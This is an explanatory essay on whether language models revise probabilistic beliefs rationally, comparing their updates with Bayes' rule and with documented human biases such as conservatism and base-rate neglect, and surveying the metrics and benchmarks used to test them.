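# Do language models revise beliefs rationally? Tests against human belief-updating biases

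## How should evidence change a belief, and where do people go wrong?

Belief updating means changing how probable one thinks a claim is in response to new evidence. Probability theory has a rule for this, Bayes' rule, and since the early 1960s psychologists and economists have compared it with what people actually do. People depart from the rule, often in the same few ways. Large language models (programs that generate text after training on enormous quantities of it) also weigh evidence when they summarise research, put probabilities on claims and grade the output of other AI systems. Because they learned from text that people wrote, they may have picked up people's mistakes. Testing whether they have requires first defining what a correct revision would be.

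### Bayes' rule and the two bags

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1: three chances that the claim is true for each chance that it is false. In odds, Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is the probability of a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If 90% of patients with a disease have a symptom and 90% of healthy people have it too, the ratio is 1, so the symptom doesn't change the odds that someone has the disease.

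Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The weight of a piece of evidence is the change it produces in the log-odds, which can be measured in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, and 20 multiply them by 100. If two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true would learn nothing about one from the other, their weights add, and neither their order nor their grouping matters.

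The standard example comes from Ward Edwards, the psychologist who pioneered this research at the University of Michigan. *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* (Benjamin, 2019), a review of the field, retells it. One container of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 70% blue and 30% red. Someone picks a container at random, draws a dozen chips from it and gets eight red and four blue. How probable is it that the chips came from the mostly red container?

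Each red chip is 70/30, or 7/3, times more probable if the bag is the mostly red one. Each blue chip has the inverse ratio, 3/7. So the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, and four reds remain:

(7/3)^4 ≈ 30

The prior odds were even, so the posterior odds are about 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%. In decibans, each red chip adds 3.7 and each blue chip subtracts 3.7, for a total of 14.7. Benjamin reports that most people's intuitive answer is roughly 70% or 80%.

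People go wrong partly because only the difference between the two counts matters, which is hard to believe. Two reds out of two are exactly as strong evidence as 51 reds out of 100. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with two decks of cards. A given mark appeared on two thirds of the cards in the first deck and one third of those in the second. The samples varied in size, but two thirds of the cards in each sample carried the mark. For 4 marked cards against 2 unmarked, the correct probability that the sample came from the first deck is 80%, and the median answer was 68%. For 8 against 4, the correct answer rises to 94%, and the median was 70%. For 40 against 20, it is 99.9999%, and the median was still 70%. Other experimenters have found people more sensitive to sample size than this, according to Benjamin, though people do rely on the proportion far more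 than they should.

The experiments behind the bag example go back to Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, a report to the US Air Force. Edwards had started with a task involving four hypotheses and twelve kinds of observation, and participants had revised their probabilities much less than Bayes' rule required. The task may have been too hard, so Edwards and his student Lawrence Phillips reduced it to two kinds of bag and two colours of chip. Five undergraduates learned how many of ten bags were mostly red and what the exact mix was, then watched 20 draws from one bag, with each chip put back before the next draw. They revised their probabilities after every chip and went through 24 such sequences without feedback.

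The students were still far too cautious. When the correct probability was above 99.9%, they gave answers between 80% and 90%. With 70–30 bags, four of the five students gave the answers that Bayes' rule would give for bags split 56–44 or more evenly. Their answers were also consistent, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

Another possibility is that people dislike the ends of the probability scale, where there is no room left to move. The same report describes a test of this with 15 students. One group divided 100 washers between two pegs to show their probabilities, another gave odds aloud, and a third set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. The groups behaved as if the 70–30 bags were 55–45, 56–44 and 57–43 respectively. So the scale matters a little, and most of the caution survives without it. (The 60–40 bags were a mess: most of the students in the two odds groups simply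 gave the ratio of red chips to blue as their odds, and the experimenters set those data aside.)

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, then reported three experiments in which the caution did not depend on the prior or the amount of data, but shrank when each chip was less informative. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, reported that people generally need two to five observations to change their beliefs as much as one should. Edwards favoured the explanation that people understand each chip well enough but fail to combine the evidence from several chips correctly. For this reason, the 1965 report had already proposed that human experts judge how probable each datum would be under each hypothesis and that a computer combine their judgments.

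### The Grether form

Economists usually describe such answers with a formula from Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*. It is Bayes' rule with two exponents:

stated posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

This is Bayes' rule when c = d = 1. A person underweights the evidence if c is below 1 and underweights the prior if d is below 1.

Say someone answers 75% in the example of the two bags. The stated odds are 3 to 1. The prior odds are even, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so d drops out. What remains is 3 = (29.6)^c, and therefore c = ln 3 / ln 29.6 ≈ 0.32. About a third of the weight of the evidence has reached the stated belief, 4.8 decibans out of 14.7. An answer of 70% would give c = 0.25: an excess of four red chips has done the work of one. Edwards's "two to five observations" corresponds to values of c between 0.5 and 0.2, and in the washers group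 of the 1965 study the fitted exponents ran from 0.145 to 0.314. (Edwards was already using the c half of the formula there, as a rough description and no more.)

A claim with an uneven prior shows the combined effect of the two exponents. If the prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, the correct posterior is 50%.

| c | d | Name for the departure | Stated posterior |
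|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none (Bayes' rule) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | conservatism | 25% |
| 1.5 | 1 | overreaction | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | base-rate neglect | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | conservatism and base-rate neglect | 50% |

Two of these rows show a problem for anyone designing such a test. A person who makes both errors can still give exactly the right answer. An answer of 75% may come from overreaction to the evidence or from neglect of the prior, and the experimenter can't tell which from the answer alone. An experimenter can measure c alone by using even priors, as in the bag example, or d alone by offering evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1. Otherwise, separating the two takes many problems and a regression.

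Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, describe conservatism as producing too little movement and base-rate neglect as producing too much, so the net result depends on which is stronger. This is right when the evidence goes against the prior, as in the table, but when the evidence supports the prior, base-rate neglect also produces too little movement. With a prior of 90% and the same evidence, the correct posterior is 98.8%, but someone with d = 0.5 reaches only 96.4%.

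Benjamin pooled 147 problems with even priors, drawn from 14 papers, and got an average c of 0.20, or 0.38 in the experiments that paid for accuracy. For d, the pooled estimate was 0.60, or 0.43 with payment. Where participants updated after each new signal, the averages across papers were higher, at 0.53 for c and 0.88 for d. I would not treat any of these values as a constant of human nature, and neither does Benjamin, because the average c was 0.70 after a single draw and falls as samples grow. The effect of payment on d is also unclear. The lower pooled d in paid experiments suggests more neglect of priors, but Grether's original experiment found clear neglect among inexperienced or unpaid participants and weaker evidence of it among the rest.

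A c near 1 also doesn't prove that someone has learned to reason well. Benjamin describes a 1975 experiment in which Donnell and DuCharme told participants the correct posterior after each of 60 problems. Their underreaction disappeared, mostly within the first ten problems. When the experimenters then switched to a kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right, the trained participants overshot because they had learned to give more extreme numbers.

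### Five ways of going wrong

Conservatism, or underreaction, means changing a belief in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. People usually show it in experiments where they judge which bag some chips were drawn from, although Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found overreaction to weak evidence.

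Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when interpreting specific evidence. For example, a doctor might see a positive test and forget that the disease is rare.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out evidence that fits what one already believes, or to give such evidence extra weight. In Grether's terms, the extra weight means that c is larger for evidence that supports a belief than for evidence against it, so two people with opposite priors can read the same mixed evidence and both become more certain.

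An order effect is a change in the conclusion caused only by the order of the evidence. Primacy means early items get more weight, and recency means late ones do. If a person updates item by item, a d below 1 produces recency because each update discounts everything that came before it. At Benjamin's average of 0.88, the first of ten equal items ends up with about a third of the weight of the last.

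Correlation neglect is treating reports that share a source as if they were independent. If two newspapers reprint one agency story with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined likelihood ratio is still 3, but a reader who treats the reports as independent multiplies the ratios and gets 9.

### Why Bayes' rule is the standard, and a reason for doubt

All five count as errors only if Bayes' rule is the right standard. The usual defence of the rule is that beliefs which break the laws of probability are incoherent, and that bets can show this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the simplest case, in which someone is 51% sure that a claim is true and also 51% sure that it is false. This person should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. The two tickets together cost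 $1.02 and pay exactly $1. Philosophers call a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the person but together certain to lose money, a Dutch book.

That example concerns beliefs at a single moment. For changes of belief the bets have to come at different times, and Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through one. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that some piece of evidence will turn up, and that if it does, a certain claim will be 50% probable. In fact, when it turns up, she will jump to 60%. A bookmaker makes three trades with her:

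- Beforehand, he sells her for 2 cents a ticket that pays 10 cents if the evidence turns up.
- Also beforehand, he buys from her for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, on the understanding that the deal is off if the evidence never comes.
- If the evidence does come, he sells her the same dollar ticket for 60 cents.

If it never comes, Ann loses 2 cents. If it comes, she gains 8 cents on the small ticket and loses 10 on the other two trades, whether or not the claim is true, so she still loses 2 cents. The philosopher David Lewis proved that anyone who follows an updating rule other than the Bayesian one can, in certain natural situations, be offered a set of bets like this that guarantees a loss, as *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) explains. According to the same paper, these arguments have become increasingly controversial, especially those that involve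 bets made over time.

One complaint is that the bookmaker has implausible advantages. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) points out that he bets both before and after the evidence arrives, sees the evidence himself and knows the victim's mistaken belief. The paper studies a weaker opponent, who knows how the victim updates but does not see the evidence and can offer bets only after it has arrived. Against this opponent, overreaction and underreaction are very different mistakes.

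Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and the evidence is equally likely to warrant 70% or 30%. When it warrants 70%, an overreacting person goes to 90%. An opponent offers a bet that wins $1 if the claim is true and loses $4 if it is false. The bet breaks even at 80%, so a correct reasoner would decline it, but the overreacting person accepts it at an expected loss of 50 cents. Raising the stakes raises the loss in proportion. An underreacting person, who goes only to 60% or 40%, will sometimes accept a bad bet too, such as a bet against the claim that breaks even at 65% when the evidence warrants 70%. But the same bet is on offer when the evidence warrants 30%, where it is a very good one, and the gain outweighs the loss. von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove in general that an overreacting person's expected losses have no limit, while an underreacting person cannot be made to lose on average. Underreacting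 still means passing up good bets, but the betting argument gives much less reason to condemn it than the classical version suggests.

A more serious objection is that hardly anyone knows the likelihood ratio outside the laboratory. With bags of chips, it follows from the mix of chips in each bag. For a newspaper report, a witness or a scientific paper, people have to guess it, and someone who seems to underreact may just be allowing for a bad guess. Suppose a report would appear with probability 90% if a claim were true and 10% if it were false, a ratio of 9. If the reader also thinks there is a one in five chance that the source decided whether to make the report by tossing a coin, the probabilities become 82% and 18%, and the ratio drops to about 4.6. A reader who uses this lower ratio follows Bayes' rule exactly, but an experimenter who assumed a ratio of 9 would record underreaction,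 with c = 0.69.

Edwards noticed that the Michigan students behaved as if they did not believe what the experimenter had told them about the bags. Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023) reports a related pattern across several kinds of decision. People who are unsure of the best answer give muted responses, which drift towards some intermediate value. That is arguably a sensible shortcut for somebody who lives among unreliable sources and does arithmetic badly. It doesn't excuse an answer of 70% when the experimenter has stated every number and the sample is 40 against 20. In realistic cases, though, the "correct" posterior depends partly on somebody's judgement about the evidence, and Edwards wrote in his own report that it was almost impossible to determine correct probabilities in real-world settings. He proposed building a complicated artificial world with known probabilities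 and training people to be experts on it.

Augenblick and colleagues use a test that is easier to run, at least where there is a long record of beliefs, because it doesn't require knowing the likelihood ratio. If someone updates correctly, the squared changes in their probability, summed from the starting point until the truth is known, must on average equal their initial uncertainty, p(1 − p), where p is their prior. For a prior of 50%, that is 0.25. In the example where the evidence warrants 70% or 30%, a correct reasoner's total averages 0.25, while the person who jumps to 90% or 10% averages 0.41 and the one who stops at 60% or 40% averages 0.23. The test needs many cases, and it cannot show that any particular change of mind was a mistake.

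## What is a language model's belief, and how is its revision tested?

The students in Edwards's laboratory reported their probabilities by moving washers between pegs or naming odds. With a language model, several numbers could count as its probability for a claim, and they can differ even for the same model and question. An experimenter therefore has to choose which number to use before comparing the model's belief with anything.

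### Reading a probability from a model

The simplest method is to describe a situation to the model, ask for a probability from 0 to 100, and treat the answer as the model's belief. This works with any model, including commercial ones that outsiders can use only by sending text and reading the response.

A model also computes probabilities whenever it writes. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An experimenter with access to these probabilities can stop the text just before the answer and read the probability of "yes".

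The remaining common method is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. For a one-word answer at ordinary settings, each answer's share of the total approaches its token probability. If the model reasons in writing first, the reasoning may differ between runs, and the count averages over all of them. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses token probabilities instead, because samples alone make it hard to tell a change of belief from random variation between samples. But counting can also record refusals, which a single probability leaves out. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for automated scientific discovery, lets the model decline to comment. Fifty "yes" and fifty "no" answers suggest that the evidence is evenly balanced. Five of each and ninety refusals also give 50% "yes" among the "yes" and "no" answers, but they suggest that the model has little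 evidence.

A model's explicit answers and its token probabilities can disagree badly. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly without using the same information in its next-token probabilities. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Same Answer, Different Future* (November 2026), found a starker case. They showed Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, a list of 64 coin tosses. When the share of heads rose by 10 percentage points, the model's token probability of heads on the next toss rose by 7.4 points, but its stated estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses rose by 0.2.

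Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can also train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a hidden fact from those activations. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B while the models played games with hidden cards, roles or strategies. In four of five tasks, the probes inferred the hidden facts more accurately than the models did when asked. The activations therefore contained the information, but the models may not have used it, since they often played worse than someone acting on the probe's answers would have.

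### What "belief" assumes

Most of this research uses "belief" in a limited sense. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for testing whether a user's opinions distort a model's probabilities, treats a belief as the estimate that a prompt elicits, without assuming that the estimate corresponds to an internal state. A model can have beliefs in this sense without being conscious or holding convictions as a person does.

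Still, a stated probability would hardly count as a belief if it had no connection to anything else the model did. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check this connection in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a diagnosis, then asked for a decision about the same patient in a separate conversation. If the stated probability sums up everything the model has inferred about the patient, the decision should not help predict who is ill once that probability is known. If a model rates a group of patients at 30%, and those it chooses to treat turn out to be ill more often than those it sends home, its decisions draw on information that the 30% left out.

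A model that gave random probabilities and acted at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also checked that decisions shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. Across four medical settings, the stated probabilities left out some information, though not much in the strongest models.

Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, argues that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a system if doing so helps someone predict what it will do next. This view requires some standard of rationality, because any behaviour looks reasonable if one attributes strange enough beliefs to the system. Wilder also asks whether the belief belongs to the model alone, the model with certain instructions, or the model with the whole conversation so far. Experiments measure a model with a particular prompt, so their results may not hold for other prompts.

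Bayesian behavior doesn't show what happens inside the model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend flights after seeing which ones a user chose earlier. Quite different beliefs about the user's tastes can lead to the same recommendation, so the researchers had to probe and alter the models' activations to find out whether the models held the right beliefs and acted on them.

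### Problems with a known answer

An exact posterior is the clearest benchmark for the model's probability. If the prompt states the prior and every likelihood, as with the bags of chips, the experimenter can compute the posterior and measure how far the model's answer is from it.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built a test of this kind called ProteinWorld. For each problem, they generate fictional protein classes, attributes and experiments, with random probabilities connecting them, so the model can't rely on remembered biology. The model picks experiments and revises its probabilities after each result, and a program applies Bayes' rule to the same results.

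A good score on such a test shows that a model can combine probabilities it is given. The model may do this by recognising a textbook exercise or by running code, but neither method will help much with a witness statement that comes without likelihoods.

### The model's own priors and likelihoods

Realistic evidence doesn't come with a prior and likelihoods, but the experimenter can ask the model for them. *BASIL* does this, computes the posterior they imply, and compares it with the posterior the model gives. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, also test updates against a model's own beliefs, and Filbry and colleagues look for sets of probabilities that would expose a model to a Dutch book.

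This standard can be used to test a model on almost any subject, but it measures only internal consistency. A model that thinks a coin landing heads is strong evidence of rain can pass if it updates accordingly. The test also requires the model's likelihoods. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) shows that when there are finitely many possibilities and none is ruled out in advance, a prior places essentially no restriction on the posterior of someone who may be wrong about how the evidence arises. A jump from 20% to 95% could be Bayesian for a person who considers the evidence overwhelming.

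Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (July 2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, applied the standard to token probabilities. Their examples were short pieces of text in ten categories, such as novelists. In one, a speaker who has been discussing literature says "My favourite author is", and the researchers calculated the prior odds as the ratio of the probabilities that the model gave to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare". They then inserted a sentence in which the speaker prefers reading social observers, and measured the ratio again to get the posterior odds. For the likelihoods, they had the speaker name Austen or Shakespeare as a favourite first, then measured the probability that the model gave to "social observers" as the speaker's preferred reading.

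The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the update the model should make, and the change in its log-odds is the update it made. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the two over 6,460 such comparisons. The researchers also fitted a line through the points. Its slope, the update gradient, measures how large the actual updates were relative to the expected ones. They tested models trained only to predict text, not to hold conversations.

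| Model family | Parameters in billions, smaller and larger model | BCC | Update gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 |

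Larger models were more coherent in every family, apart from one pair of GPT-2 models. Across all the models, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Yet every model updated too little. If "social observers" is four times as probable after Austen as after Shakespeare, the odds in favor of Austen should quadruple, a shift of 6 decibans. With the larger Llama model's gradient of 0.457, they would shift by only 2.8 decibans, which is slightly less than doubling.

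The test uses a correlation because average error would give a perfect score to a model that assigned every token the same probability. Such a model's likelihood ratios would all be 1 and its odds would never change, so its expected and actual updates would both be zero. Imran and colleagues suspect that an error-based measure explains why an earlier study found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The gradient matters too, because a model that always moved a tenth of the right distance would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

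I am cautious about the size of the shortfall, though. The gradient was lower when the evidence was an improbable piece of text, and random error in the measured likelihood ratios would flatten the line even for a model that updated correctly. The models were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and Imran and colleagues note that token probabilities may not reflect the beliefs that guide a model's actions.

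Sobotka and colleagues later used the same measure on both stated beliefs and beliefs read with probes. In simple repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B's probed beliefs changed by about the right amount at first, but by too little in later rounds. By round 10, their BCC had fallen to less than half its initial value.

### When a coherent update predicts worse

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, May 2026) measures coherence with the "information processing gap". The measure draws on Arnold Zellner's 1988 work, which treats an updating rule as taking in information (a prior and a likelihood) and putting out information (a new belief and the overall probability of the evidence). The gap is the information put out minus the information taken in, which equals the average log ratio of the new belief to the Bayesian posterior, weighted by the new belief.

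Suppose a model gives a claim a prior of 50% and says the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9. Its own numbers imply a posterior of 90%. If it answers 75%, the gap is

0.75 × ln(0.75/0.90) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.10) ≈ 0.09

The gap is zero only if it answers 90%. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) stresses that the "loss" here is a loss of coherence with the prior and likelihood, not distance from the truth.

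Chen and colleagues compared several ways of having models incorporate evidence. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen's group used four fixed hypotheses and computed the reference posterior from the model's own priors and likelihoods. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned shortcut. Surprisingly, the shortcuts often led to better performance than exact Bayesian computation on tasks that relied on the beliefs.

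Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities do not match the world. Applying Bayes' rule to wrong probabilities gives a wrong answer. If the true likelihood ratio in the example is 3, the correct posterior is 75%, so the "incoherent" answer was right and the coherent one was too confident. The error grows with more evidence. Three independent symptoms with a true ratio of 3 each multiply the odds by 27, but a model that puts each ratio at 9 will multiply them by 729. Asking the model for the posterior directly avoids this calculation, and may be more accurate if the model can judge how such cases usually turn out better than it can judge how probable each symptom is. So when a model updates less than its own likelihoods imply, forcing it to obey Bayes' rule could make its predictions worse.

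### Checking against what happened

Comparing a model's probabilities with outcomes can reveal bad inputs that a test of coherence misses. If a model gives 80% to each of a thousand claims and only 600 prove true, it is overconfident, even if its probabilities are coherent. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies this standard to biological hypotheses that laboratories have tested directly. But a single outcome is almost no evidence of whether a single update was sound, because claims correctly given 80% should still turn out false a fifth of the time. Comparison with outcomes also doesn't separate a model's skill at updating from what it knew at the start.

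*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (November 2026) examines a common design in which models forecast an event first with no background material and then with more and more of it. Ranking models by how quickly their probability for the true outcome rises can favor models whose first forecasts were poor, because a model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 percentage points, while one that starts at 40% can gain 60. The background material can also leak information about the answer. Accounting for the quality of the starting forecasts roughly tripled the measured association between updating partway through and skill at the end.

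### Revising yes-or-no beliefs

People also hold beliefs without attaching probabilities to them, and logicians have rules for revising these beliefs. The best-known rules are those of AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published them in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the AGM model and models developed from it still form the core of the field.

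Suppose someone believes that the nine o'clock train runs every Tuesday, that today is Tuesday and that the station café is open. They then learn that the train isn't running today. *AGM-Bench* tests six requirements, which apply to this case as follows:

- Success: accept the new information.
- Consistency: don't end up with contradictory beliefs, so give up either the timetable or the day of the week.
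- Inclusion: add nothing that doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the new information together.
- Vacuity: if the news had contradicted nothing, simply add it.
- Extensionality: react in the same way to a logically equivalent statement.
- Preservation: keep unrelated beliefs, such as the one about the café.

The benchmark has 2,400 artificial scenarios, some of which involve a series of revisions. All seven models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Over several revisions, they kept claims that had been withdrawn and dropped claims that the new information didn't affect. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, both from early 2025, are reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. They did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions, but their performance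 declined faster over a series.

Knowing when not to revise a belief is a separate skill. Wilie et al. (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested about 30 models and found that those good at changing their conclusions often did worse when no change was necessary. Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, in *ReviseQA*, also test logical revision, over several turns of conversation.

Logical rules can identify a clear mistake without an estimate of likelihood, but they can't represent a belief that should drop from 90% to 70%. The Success requirement is also questionable as advice for a model, because it requires accepting new information whether or not it deserves acceptance. A model that agreed with every false statement a user made would satisfy it.

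### The evidence behind an estimate

Even a model whose current probability is exactly right may respond badly to the next piece of evidence. Li and colleagues tested this with their coin tosses. An observer who starts with no idea how biased a coin is, and sees k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss this probability of heads:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The answer is 50% after 4 heads in 8 tosses, and also after 32 heads in 64. Now 16 more tosses produce 12 heads. If there were 8 earlier tosses, the probability should rise to 17/26, or 65%. If there were 64, it should rise only to 45/82, or 55%. Li and colleagues call the present estimate the content of the belief and the number of observations it is worth its weight. (This weight is a number of tosses, unlike the weight of a piece of evidence in decibans.)

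To measure the weight given to the old tosses, the researchers varied the share of heads in the old tosses and in 16 new ones, and fitted a slope for how strongly the final estimate followed each share. The weight is 16 times the slope for the old tosses divided by the slope for the new ones. For a correct observer, it equals the number of old tosses.

The models saw the same 64 tosses either as a full list or as a sentence stating how many heads and tails there had been. A Bayesian would treat the two alike. The researchers picked cases where the list and the summary had led a model to estimates within two percentage points of each other, and then added the same new tosses. In four of the six models tested this way, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary. Only Qwen3-32B's estimate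 moved by the correct amount in both cases when the question was the probability of heads on the next toss. When the researchers asked instead for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, this model gave the summary about five times the weight of the list.

Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when the tosses were listed, and of 9 to 151 when they were summarized. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Li and colleagues suggest that the models reconstruct the weight of the evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count. Consistent with this, when three of the Qwen models wrote down the counts and added the new ones before answering, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer reflected the wrong count.

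Three commercial models did fairly well. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave the summary and the list each a weight near 64, although Opus 5.5 has a reasoning step that users can't turn off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. How a model weighs a summary matters for AI systems that replace a long conversation with one to save space, because the summary may preserve a conclusion but make it much too easy or too hard to change.

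### How to read the coefficients

Several of the coefficients reported in this field have a correct value of 1, but a value below 1 indicates underreaction for some and overreaction for others. Suppose the evidence for a claim with even prior odds is worth 10 decibans, and a model overreacts by shifting its belief by 20. Grether's formula predicts the stated belief from the evidence, so the model's c is 2. A calibration slope predicts the outcomes from the stated belief, so for the same model it is 0.5.

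Some coefficients don't require a likelihood. The *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether the prior predicts the direction of an update, which it shouldn't. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls, as Augenblick and colleagues do for people. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) describes models as gradually forgetting older evidence, which is a mistake if the facts are fixed but may be sensible if they are changing.

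| Coefficient | Correct value | Below it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on evidence (Grether's c; α in Chan and colleagues) | 1 | underreaction | overreaction |
| Weight on the prior (Grether's d; β in Chan and colleagues) | 1 | base-rate neglect | too much weight on the prior |
| Update gradient (Imran and colleagues) | 1 | underreaction | overreaction |
| BCC (Imran and colleagues) | 1 | updates fit the expected ones less closely, whatever their size | impossible |
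| Calibration slope | 1 | probabilities too extreme, as after overreaction | probabilities too cautious |
| Discount on old evidence (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 if the facts are fixed | older evidence fades | older evidence grows in importance |
| Weight in observations (Li and colleagues) | number of observations seen | new evidence moves the belief too far | new evidence moves it too little |
| *Martingale Score* | 0 | updates tend to run against the prior | updates tend to reinforce the prior |
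| Excess movement | 0 | too little movement | too much movement |

### Comparing models with people

To claim that models are more or less biased than people, we need to compare them with people who did the same task, because human results vary too much between tasks for a general figure to be a fair benchmark. Benjamin's averages for c are all below 1, but *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) reports an experiment in which people had a c of 2.196 and a d of 0.681. A model with a c of 1.5 would seem to respond to evidence much more strongly than people do if we used Benjamin's averages, but less strongly if we used that experiment.

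In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) compare language models closely with people by reusing a task from a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues. In the task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants estimate who is the doctor, learn that one of the two recently performed surgery, and estimate again. They also say what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the reference posterior can be calculated from their own answers. Vitali and Banaji kept the original wording but added instructions and a fixed answer format. They collected 420 responses each from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and re-analysed the data from 294 of the original participants.

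Both models came close to human performance, but such comparisons are fragile. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. Claude's posteriors were all 100% when it estimated the likelihoods first, but their median was 95% when it estimated them last. People also showed an order effect, but a smaller one. The spread of answers also means something different in each group, because 420 responses from one model are repeated draws from a single system, while 294 people differ in what they know and how they reason.

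People and language models must also have the same amount of experience with the task. *CogBench* (2024) took the probabilities for its urn problems from a human experiment in which participants trained over many trials, and it used only their first trial for comparison. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) fits the same model of departures from Bayes' rule to people and language models, which puts differences in memory or strategy on the same scale.

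Testing a language model with the original wording of the most famous problems is risky because its training data may include the problems, their solutions and decades of commentary on why people get them wrong. Changing the story and the numbers reduces that risk, but the experimenter then has to give the new version to people too, because the old human data no longer match.

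## Do models move too little or too much when evidence arrives?

Studies of people have found both. In the experiments with bags of chips, people mostly change their beliefs too little. But stock prices swing more than the news seems to justify, and people who forecast a series of numbers tend to overreact to its latest movement. These findings looked contradictory partly because the studies involved evidence of very different strength.

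### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick and colleagues noticed a lack of laboratory work on weak evidence. Benjamin's review covers 21 papers in which people judged which of two mirror-image bags chips had been drawn from, and none used a bag more evenly mixed than 60–40. One chip from a 60–40 bag provides 1.8 decibans of evidence. Much everyday evidence, such as one more opinion poll or a day's share prices, is probably weaker.

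In March 2021, the researchers gave 500 people recruited online a version with playing cards. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability, then showed the suit of one card from it. For example, the green deck might hold more spades and the purple deck more diamonds by the same margin. Participants then stated how probable each deck was. The split between suits varied across sixteen levels, from almost even to about 95–5, so a single card provided between 0.1 and 13 decibans of evidence. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the percentages hard to work out at a glance. Five randomly chosen participants received a bonus of $100 or $10, and accurate answers improved their chances of getting $100.

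Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. On average, though, participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. They switched from overreaction to underreaction at a split of roughly 64–36, where a card carries 2.5 decibans. The fitted curve has a simple form if both weights are in decibans:

perceived weight = (true weight)^0.76 × 2.5^0.24

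This is a kind of average between the card's true weight and a typical weight of 2.5.

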